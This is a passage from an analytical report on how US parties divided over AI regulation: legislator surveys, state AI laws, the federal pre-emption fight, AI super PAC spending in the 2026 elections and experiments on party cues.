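The parties were much further apart on what to do. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without making formal rules, and 8% would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support building government expertise in AI.

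These figures come from about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With so few people, chance could shift the gap between the parties by roughly 17 points in either direction. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is too large to be due to chance. But the real gap in worry, measured at 6 points, could be about 20, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean that the parties were equally worried. The response rate was also low, and legislators who already cared about AI were probably more likely to reply, a bias that the margin of error doesn't cover.

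Legislators also divided by party over some uses of AI. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. The parties nearly agreed about self-driving cars (28% and 31%) and about the software that recommends products and posts (53% and 48%). This fits the idea that AI divides the parties where it involves an issue they already disagreed about, but the wording of the questions may have contributed. The question about policing mentioned that civil rights groups object to the software, and respondents could have inferred their party's position from that. The question about cars mentioned only malfunctions and hacking.

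Local officials showed a similar pattern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022, and another 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

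The narrowing is less certain than it looks. In the raw percentages, it was 16 points, give or take about 11. But Hatz and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for how strongly officials agreed, their personal characteristics and the large number of comparisons. In that analysis, support rose significantly among officials as a whole, but the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant. The study also didn't track individual officials over time, so it can't show which of them changed their minds.

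In the same survey, Democrats and Republicans differed significantly on only two of 17 possible effects of AI, such as fewer jobs or more surveillance. The two were physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were more pessimistic about both. The parties differed on 13 of 15 specific policies. The widest gaps were over a universal basic income, higher corporate taxes and wage subsidies, which the parties were arguing about long before AI. Stricter data privacy rules were one of the two exceptions. In the survey of state legislators, majorities of both parties also said they would support a privacy law, with 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favor.

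Before 2024, officials disagreed mainly about government. Neither party seems to have had a line on how dangerous AI is, so real differences in values explain this early division better than a party line does.

### What united or split the parties in three states

Officials may vote differently from what they tell a researcher, so Jacobson and colleagues also studied the hearings, debates and votes behind five AI laws, which they grouped into four cases. They chose laws that imposed rules, because a law that only sets up a task force gives the parties little to fight over.

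#### Idaho drops a test for bias

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law on pretrial risk assessment, software that helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and its supporters warned of racial discrimination. One legislator denied that such bias existed. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers also objected, because he thought the existing bail system was unfair to poor defendants. He considered that unfairness a bigger problem than a "theoretical" flaw in an algorithm that could help to replace the system.

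The bill narrowly passed committee. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then dropped the bias test and kept a requirement to make all documents about the software public, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed this version unanimously.

Idaho is the study's best evidence that a bill's contents affect its support, because the same legislators considered both versions in the same session. It is less clear what won them over. Removing the bias test took race out of the debate, but it also removed a requirement that some people thought technically impossible to meet. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union had also told legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which interested some who had opposed the bill. Republicans dominated the legislature, so the sponsor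 mostly had to persuade members of his own party.

The vote doesn't prove that the law was wise, either. Jeff Clayton, who runs a trade association for bail insurers, helped write and amend the bill. His members stood to lose business if software led judges to release more defendants without bail. He told legislators that if they could not solve the problem of bias, they should at least require transparency.

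#### Illinois asks employers to report race

In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. A Republican representative called it a good "personal protection bill", and the state's Chamber of Commerce supported it.

Two years later, legislators considered an amendment that would require employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires if the employers relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The amendment included no penalties, and a Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". It passed, but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, some because of the burden on small businesses.

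The amendment introduced race and a reporting duty together, so the votes don't show which one opponents objected to. Votes on a bill that made employers report something unrelated to race, such as how many applicants the software rejected, would help separate the two.

The debate also showed why Democrats might regret settling for an easy agreement. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned that requiring employers to notify applicants might not prevent discrimination and could still give employers cover to use the software.

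#### Colorado splits on insurance but not on facial recognition

In 2021 Colorado's legislature passed a law to stop insurers' algorithms from discriminating against protected groups. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it, and no academics testified. The vote followed party lines, with Republicans against.

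A year later, the legislature paused new purchases of facial recognition software by police and public schools. Republicans in the survey tended to dislike firm restrictions like this one, but some of them voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill. All six academics who gave evidence supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. An association of police chiefs recommended a pause.

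The academics may have helped persuade some Republicans to vote for the facial recognition bill. The survey gives this some support, since legislators in both parties ranked academics second among the people to listen to about AI's ethical effects. But the bills also differed in other ways. The insurance bill restricted private companies that had lobbied for decades, while the facial recognition bill restricted government bodies and had some support from the police. Some Republicans might have voted for it even without the academics' involvement.

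#### What the cases leave out

All five bills became law, so the study misses any that failed because the parties could not agree. Democrats in Colorado had the votes to pass the insurance bill alone. In a state where neither party could do that, a similar bill might have failed and been left out of the study. The study therefore probably overstates how common cooperation was, as Jacobson and colleagues partly acknowledge. The cases also date from a time when AI developers were new to lobbying, and Clearview would be less likely to be alone in its opposition in Colorado today.

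### Congress in June 2026

The evidence for a party split in Congress comes mainly from Anusha Mathur's database of 256 members for NOTUS, in which nearly 70% of Republicans were positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical. Sponsoring a bill to preserve state AI laws probably put a member in the "critical" group. Arguing for deregulation to advance AI, as Senator Mike Lee of Utah did when he called for faster permits for AI infrastructure, probably put a member in the "positive" group. Mathur classed members as "mixed" if they seemed to be truly in the centre.

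These labels combine opinions that don't always go together. A Republican might defend state AI laws because he believes in states' rights, and a Democrat might want both more data centres and compulsory tests of frontier models. The database is therefore a better guide to whether members want to help or restrain the industry than to how dangerous they think AI is. Ten members gave Mathur interviews and 38 sent statements, so most of the labels depend on one journalist's reading.

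Mathur's decision to let members challenge their labels also affected the result. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress ignored the problems AI creates. After she emailed him, he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and she moved him from "critical" to "mixed". About a dozen Democrats, roughly 9% of those in the database, made the same move. If she had kept her first labels, nearly 70% of Democrats would have been labeled critical, almost the same as the share of Republicans labeled positive.

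Neither figure is obviously right, because the remarks Mathur found may also not reflect a member's full views. A stronger study would have two people code the statements independently, without knowing the speaker's party, and score concern about AI's dangers separately from support for regulation.

The interviews suggest the split was still largely about regulation. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, said Democrats wanted "a heavier hand", and Vince Fong, a California Republican, said more rules now would stifle innovation. But none of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation.

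### The fight over pre-emption

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws has divided Republicans more than any other AI issue in Congress, because the party has traditionally favored both light regulation of business and state over federal power. Pre-emption would stop fifty states from writing their own rules for businesses, but it would also take power from the states.

#### The 99–1 vote

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a ban on state AI rules at a hearing in May 2025. House Republicans put a ten-year version into Trump's budget bill, and the House passed it. Supporters in the Senate changed it so that states could get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure only if they held back on regulating AI. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors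 in a letter opposing it, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was a crucial vote. Tennessee is the home of the country music industry and has a law against using AI to copy an artist's voice without permission. The weekend before the vote, Cruz offered to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws like Tennessee's, along with those that protect children. He said that Trump had called this "a terrific agreement". On Monday night Blackburn backed out and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it shortly after four in the morning on 1 July.

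Republicans were far less united against the ban than the tally suggests. They held 53 of the 100 seats and every Democrat opposed the ban, so four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it. Once it was certain to fail, the other Republicans had little to gain from supporting a ban that many of their governors disliked. Even Cruz voted to delete it. The only senator who voted to keep it was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed Trump's wider budget bill.

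Anywhere from about four to 52 Republican senators may therefore have objected to the ban. People on both sides thought it had come close to surviving. Cruz said his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck with it, and Jim Steyer, whose organisation Common Sense Media campaigned against the ban, said that hours before the vote it had looked as though the ban might survive.

#### Why some Republicans dissented

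Few of the dissenters' reasons concerned loss of control. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists the rights of state governments, threats to jobs, and fake videos that impersonate people. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, celebrated the vote with the words "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

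Blackburn told MeriTalk, for its article *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, that until Congress had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She later proposed a large federal AI bill whose full title included the aim of ending "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Greene, by contrast, wrote in November that states "must retain the right to regulate" AI. A good federal law might win Blackburn's vote for pre-emption, but probably not the vote of someone with Greene's view.

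A vote against pre-emption is poor evidence that a Republican wants stricter federal rules for AI companies. Some of the dissenters opposed pre-emption because they thought it gave Washington too much power, and they would presumably oppose a federal licence for frontier models for the same reason.

#### A second attempt and an executive order

Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the ban was back under consideration by late November 2025 and that Republicans were openly split over it. According to Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, party leaders tried to attach it to must-pass legislation and failed again. Trump responded with his December executive order, which told David Sacks and the president's chief science adviser to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to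 Congress. Toscano and Stone wrote their report for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation that has campaigned against pre-emption.

#### Federal rules in exchange for limits on the states

The 2025 proposals would have stopped states from regulating AI but would not have replaced state rules with federal ones. In 2026, the sponsors of new bills offered federal rules in exchange for limits on state regulation.

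| Proposal | Limit on state laws | Federal rules in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year ban on most AI laws | None | The Senate deleted it |
| Cruz's compromise, June 2025 | Five-year ban, with exemptions | None | Cruz withdrew it |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of leading developers twice a year | The sponsors revised it |
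| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Narrower than in the June draft | Published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports | It went to committee |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Senators were still negotiating |

Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 ban, and Lori Trahan, who wanted more oversight of AI, wrote the June draft. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI policy, regarded it as a real compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted by Roll Call thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

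On 16 June more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the limits on state laws. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Republicans hold more state legislative seats than Democrats, so rates are a fairer comparison than counts. If the parties' shares of seats had not changed much since 2021, about 3.1% of Democratic state legislators and 2.5% of Republican ones signed. The letter is good evidence that the cause attracted both parties about equally, but little evidence of what the 97% who did not sign thought.

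Pre-emption also takes some power away from state politicians, which gives them a reason to oppose it that has nothing to do with AI or party. This may be why Republican governors and state legislators were more willing to defy the president than Republicans in Congress, who would gain power over the states. If so, members of Congress who used to serve in state legislatures should be more sceptical of pre-emption than colleagues from the same party who did not.

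Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting reactions to their draft and then narrowed its limits on state laws, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also create a senior post for AI security in the Commerce Department. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another campaign group, wanted more changes, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

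By mid-September, Senate negotiators were considering a similar exchange. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft with a duty of care for AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would have gone further than the House bill by letting the government block models it considered unsafe.

These bills suggest that a deal between the parties is possible when each gets something it wants, but they also show that it would be fragile. Six sponsors are a tiny part of the House, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill beyond its referral to committees in July. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends in January 2027. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably base legislation on their own party's framework instead of Trahan's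 compromise.

### Whether politicians divided before voters

If voters take their views on AI from politicians, the politicians should have divided first. The answer depends on which disagreement one means.

Politicians divided early over regulation. Colorado legislators split along party lines in a vote on insurance in 2021, and Republican and Democratic state legislators were already far apart on formal regulation that winter. At the time, Republican voters were, if anything, becoming more wary of AI than Democratic voters. But the legislators were repeating an old argument about business regulation, so voters could learn little from their votes about whether AI itself was dangerous.

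The later switch, when Democratic voters became more sceptical than Republican voters, is harder to attribute to Congress. In Jason Jones's daily survey, Republican support for AI development moved above Democratic support in December 2024, the same month that the bipartisan House task force published its joint recommendations. If voters were following anyone then, it was probably Trump, who had just won the election, or prominent supporters such as Elon Musk. Even allowing for the small monthly samples, the switch almost certainly came before the Senate's vote on pre-emption.

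Nobody has published a comparable measure of Congress from before 2026. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that cooperation had "ground to a halt" within three years, but memory is unreliable for exact timing. Researchers could date the change more reliably by using Mathur's method to code public statements from 2023 onwards and grouping them by month. This could show whether the parties in Congress moved apart before or after December 2024.

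Republican-leaning voters did not simply adopt Trump's position on pre-emption. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people and found that these voters were fairly neutral nationally about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws. In Michigan and Louisiana, they were strongly inclined to turn against such candidates. The result calls for some caution because the institute behind the survey opposes pre-emption. The survey is also only a partial test of party cues, because Republican voters were hearing one message from Trump and the opposite from Republican governors and senators.

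Local officials could have been following their voters. Support for regulation among Republican officials rose between 2022 and 2023, when Republican voters were also wary of AI. Both groups may instead have been reacting to ChatGPT.

A direct comparison would require asking politicians and voters the same questions at the same times. This would be fairly easy, since Jacobson and colleagues took many of their questions from an earlier survey of the public. If they surveyed both groups every year, and a partisan gap appeared among legislators one year and among their voters the next, that would be much better evidence that politicians lead voters than any single survey of Congress.

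## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 election cycle. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The largest network wanted light regulation and its main rival wanted stronger safeguards, but each supported candidates in both parties. In November, most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, and Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

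This case fits poorly with the theory that organised interests push an issue towards one party. The groups with the most money tried to keep allies in both parties, yet Democrats in several states ended the year campaigning against the industry.

### Two networks and their model

Technology investors and executives launched the super PAC network Leading the Future in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, as a backer and puts the total raised at $125 million. The network wanted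 one national set of AI rules that would override state laws.

Its founders copied Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as raising a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour rules the industry opposes, and spending generously on allies and possible allies in both parties. The advertisements need not mention the industry. Fortune (2024) reported that the crypto groups' ads in that year's battleground races avoided the subject of cryptocurrency.

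Fairshake also spent small sums on candidates who were going to win anyway, which rewarded loyalty and improved its record. In 2026 it reported winning 86 of its 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A high win rate therefore mainly reflects a group's choice of safe races.

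Leading the Future ran a separate arm for each party. The Republican arm, American Mission, spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. AI and crypto groups also spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries in March and mostly lost, as Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*.

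Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it, and like that group had an arm for each party. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections. That condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free its remaining donations for campaigns.

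By late June, the safety side had outspent the groups favouring light regulation in the primaries, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to figures in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). AI companies and their executives funded both sides, so the industry did not have a single interest that one party could adopt or reject.

### The Alex Bores race

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety standards. Josh Vlasto, who speaks for both Leading the Future and the crypto groups, told Weigel that Bores was a front for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. Bores, who was far from leading the race, said "They sound terrified"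 and welcomed the attention.

Leading the Future later spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge counted a total of $21.3 million from the two networks, while Rogelberg's total of $27 million includes other groups on the safety side.

Micah Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

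Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attack had backfired. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before it and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores's rise did follow the attack, but his allies also spent roughly twice as much as his attackers, and serious candidates usually become better known as a primary approaches. One race can't show how much of his rise came from anger at the super PAC. The result also doesn't show that Leading the Future defeated him, because Lasher was already expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

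The money funded a contest between two Democrats who agreed about regulating AI, so it could hardly have changed the party's position, whoever won. The order of events also contradicts a simple version of the organised-interests theory, because Bores wrote his bill before the super PAC attacked him for it. However, interest groups were involved in AI laws before any super PAC was. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state legislation.

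Kovacevich thought the networks were less interested in voters than in other politicians. One was warning legislators that it would attack anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and the other was promising to support legislators who did. If the warning worked, its effect would not appear in election results, but researchers could look for it in state legislatures. They could check whether members who planned to run for Congress sponsored fewer AI bills after November 2025 than before, compared with colleagues who had no such plans.

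Doug Fiefia, a Republican, refused the White House's request to drop an AI transparency bill and criticised AI super PACs in his campaign. He won his race for the Utah state Senate on the day Bores lost. Karianne Lisonbee lost another Utah race that day. She had tried to make a huge proposed data centre the main issue against Representative Blake Moore, a fellow Republican who had not opposed the project.

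### How Trump voters react to a candidate's position

The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes pre-emption, tried to measure whether a candidate's position on AI loses votes. In its survey, Toscano and Stone asked each respondent about a 2026 House candidate, randomly assigning the candidate's party (Democratic or Republican) and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. They then subtracted the share of respondents who became less likely to support the candidate from the share who became more likely.

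Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties with their own voters. Supporting pre-emption had no consistent effect. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, it lost Republican candidates support among both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned voters. Elsewhere it did not hurt them, and in the states where Trump did worst, it made Republican-aligned voters like them more. Supporting faster permits for power plants did at most "extremely modest" damage among Republicans in the strongest Trump states.

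Random assignment means that the position itself caused the difference in answers, but it does not make the answers good predictions of how people will vote. Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about changing their vote "with a grain of salt". Respondents knew one fact about an imaginary candidate. In a real election, a Republican voter who dislikes pre-emption must usually choose between a Republican who supports it and a Democrat with whom the voter disagrees about nearly everything else. The voter has a freer choice in a primary, where losing support over pre-emption would be most dangerous to a politician in a safe Republican state.

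The sponsor's stance shows more in the report's conclusions than in the experiment's design. The report states that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners", but its own results for Republicans in Democratic states contradict this. The Institute for Family Studies' shorter summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, predicts that these voters will reject Republicans who push policies to accelerate AI. The results on power plants do not support so strong a claim. The institute's earlier polls had found Americans opposed to pre-emption by three to one, but in this experiment Republicans nationally were close to neutral about candidates who supported it. Many people evidently oppose the policy but do not care enough to vote on it.

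### What happened in November

The AI networks were cautious in the general election. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the autumn, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Graham, the candidate it spent the most on in a competitive race, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

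Those defeats are weak evidence of a backlash against AI money, because Republicans who received none were losing too. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists other reasons to expect a Democratic victory: high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party.

#### The votes on data centres

The local ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding directly about data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states and reported that the industry lost 40 of them (quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) counted 47 measures, of which the industry lost 46, and 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes were for restriction.

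The results hardly varied with local politics. In Wilmington, Ohio, in a strongly Republican county, about 80% voted to overturn the council's rezoning of land for data centres. In Alhambra, a Democratic-leaning city near Los Angeles, 83% voted to keep a ban. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. That measure did not use the words "data center", and Lundry found that support for restriction was generally lower on measures without those words (64%, against 76% on measures with them).

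Towns are more likely to hold such votes when a project has already angered residents, so these towns are not typical. But national surveys also find opposition. In the CBS News exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community.

#### Whether data centres changed votes for Congress

Estimates of how much the issue mattered depend heavily on the question asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a survey by TrueDot.ai that OpenAI paid for, 3% named data centres as the most important issue. TrueDot also tested the effect of wording by asking each half of its respondents a different question. When it asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, 57% answered "a lot" or "some". When it first asked the other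 half whether those positions had influenced them at all, 33% said yes.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) states that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. But how opponents voted does not show that the issue helped Democrats. Suppose that 40% of voters were Democrats, 35% Republicans and 25% independents, that all Democrats and Republicans voted for their own party, and that independents split evenly. With the opposition rates from the CBS poll, about 59% of opponents would have voted Democratic even if data centres had not changed any votes, because more Democrats than Republicans were opponents. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

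Democrats may nevertheless have gained issue ownership of data centres. In an exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, voters in battleground areas favoured them by 21 points on the issue, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). AP-NORC had found the parties almost level on AI in September. These results don't show that opinion changed, because one poll asked about data centres and the other about AI in general. Climate Power also has an interest in the result, since it wants politicians to campaign on data centres.

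### Money for both parties, an alliance with one

Campaign money aimed at both parties can delay a partisan split. When groups fund candidates on each side, some Democrats have a reason to oppose strict AI rules and some Republicans have a reason to support them. The spending also moves the fight into primaries, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates. Much of the 2026 spending followed this pattern. Public First backed Republicans although its best-known donor was at odds with Trump, and Leading the Future had a Democratic arm although its donors included some Trump allies.

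A visible alliance between companies and a president can have the opposite effect, at no cost to the companies. Once voters associate an industry with Trump, attacking it also means attacking him, which suits Democrats and deters Republicans. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's order against state AI laws in December 2025 made the sides clear. The process had begun by November 2025, when Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, was telling voters that "the AI industry controls this White House" and Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship after promising to make data centres pay their share of electricity costs. By August 2026 Trump was publicly defending the data-centre industry, as Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*.

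The industry's alliance with Trump explains the campaign better than its money does. Democrats attacked Republicans over the industry's links with Trump and its effect on electricity bills, and its contributions to both parties did not protect it. But not every Republican sided with the industry. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a halt to data-centre permits six weeks before the election. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium. Ordinary local opposition to construction would have given Democrats some of the same arguments even if Trump had stayed silent.

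One election cannot separate these causes, because the president's party, his friendship with AI companies and his unpopularity were all present at once. Super PACs also chose their races, so comparing the candidates they backed with others would partly measure how the groups made their choices. Precinct results could help show whether data centres affected votes. If places close to a proposed site swung further to the Democrats than similar places a few miles away, the issue probably moved votes. This method would not work for loss of control, a risk that does not vary by location and was not on any local ballot.

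Votes in the new Congress will be a better test of the money's effect. Suppose Democrats whom Leading the Future supported oppose mandatory testing of frontier models more often than they did before its support, while similar Democrats it did not support vote as they did before. Its spending will then have kept part of the party on the industry's side.

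## Experiments on party cues, framing and identity

Randomised experiments show that people often adopt a position on a policy they have only just read about because their party holds that position. People also respond to arguments, in some experiments even when their own party's leader disagrees. Experiments on AI have varied which risks people read about, who reports them and which party misuses the technology. No published experiment seems to have varied a party's position on the danger of AI itself, so the evidence on party cues comes from older subjects such as welfare and trade.

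Surveys can't rule out that Republicans became calmer about AI for reasons unrelated to Trump. An experimenter can isolate the effect of learning Trump's position by choosing at random which Republicans are told it. In a large sample, the two groups will otherwise differ only slightly, by chance, so a substantial gap in their answers must come from the cue.

### How far people follow their party

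In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen tested party cues on 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who felt strongly about welfare. Each student read a news article about an invented state programme. One version was more generous than any real programme in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other was harsher than any real programme, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Some articles reported that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the programme, and the rest reversed the figures.

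The students then rated the programme from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). These were the average ratings:

| Party in favour | Programme | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats | Harsh | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans | Generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans | Harsh | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals rated the policy 2.3 points higher when their own party supported it, and conservatives rated it 2.8 points higher when theirs did. Cohen concluded that the content of the policy had no persuasive effect once students knew the parties' positions.

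In the table, both groups of students preferred the generous version by more than a point when Republicans backed the programme. When Democrats backed it, both groups leaned towards the harsh version by about half a point. These preferences roughly cancel out in the averages, but they show that students had noticed the content. Cohen suggested that people may trust a party more when it goes against its usual leanings. If so, a Republican plan for strict AI tests might win over more people than the same plan from Democrats. Each figure in the table comes from only about nine students, so this is weak evidence at best.

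The experiment probably exaggerates how much a typical cue moves a typical voter. The students were strong partisans, and the articles also quoted politicians' arguments, which may have swayed them. When Cohen removed the quotations and gave the generous programme to 29 more liberals, the cue alone still lowered their ratings, from 5.20 among those who learned nothing about the parties to 4.07 among those who learned that Democrats opposed it. But real parties are seldom as united as 95% to 10%, and neither party in Congress was close to that on AI in June 2026.

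The students did not think their party had influenced them much. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its contribution to their opinion at 3.25, compared with 5.71 for the details of the proposal and 5.88 for their own philosophy of government. Pollsters who ask voters why they changed their minds about AI are therefore unlikely to hear about party cues, even if cues were the reason.

In a further study of 31 conservatives, those who knew the parties' positions reported reading just as closely as the others and remembered about as many details, so laziness did not explain the effect either. A final study indicated that the cue changed what people assumed about the policy. In Cohen's example, a Republican who hears that the party supports a job-training programme may think of it as teaching skills, and otherwise as giving money away. A proposal for "mandatory testing of frontier models" is at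 least as open to interpretation.

Because Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on the same policies, Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him.

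That last result may be compatible with the theory that cues reach attentive voters first, despite seeming to contradict it. The experimenters delivered the cue to everyone, while outside an experiment many people who ignore politics never hear it. The least informed people may therefore be the easiest to persuade with a cue, even if they are the last to hear it.

A cue from the opposing party can also change opinions. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement in two experiments. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. If opinion on AI works the same way, Republican voters could become less supportive of safety rules because Democrats support them, even if Trump says nothing.

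In a set of four experiments, participants followed their party's position less, on average, when it came with a suggestion that special interests had shaped it, although the fourth experiment departed from this pattern. They still tended to think the party had the better arguments. Democrats' attacks on the AI industry's ties to Trump might therefore make some Republicans less willing to follow him on AI, though nobody has tested that.

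### Whether a cue shuts out arguments

A person can follow a party and still listen to its opponents. Whether people do is the main point on which these experiments conflict.

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave people an argument for a policy and an argument against it, each either strong or weak. They combined each of the four pairings with three kinds of information about the parties' positions: none, that they were not far apart, or that they were polarised (*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, 2026). The policies were oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. When people knew nothing of the parties' positions, or knew the parties were only mildly divided, the stronger argument usually prevailed. When the parties were polarised, people sided with their own party even if it had the weaker argument,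 and they were more confident in their opinions.

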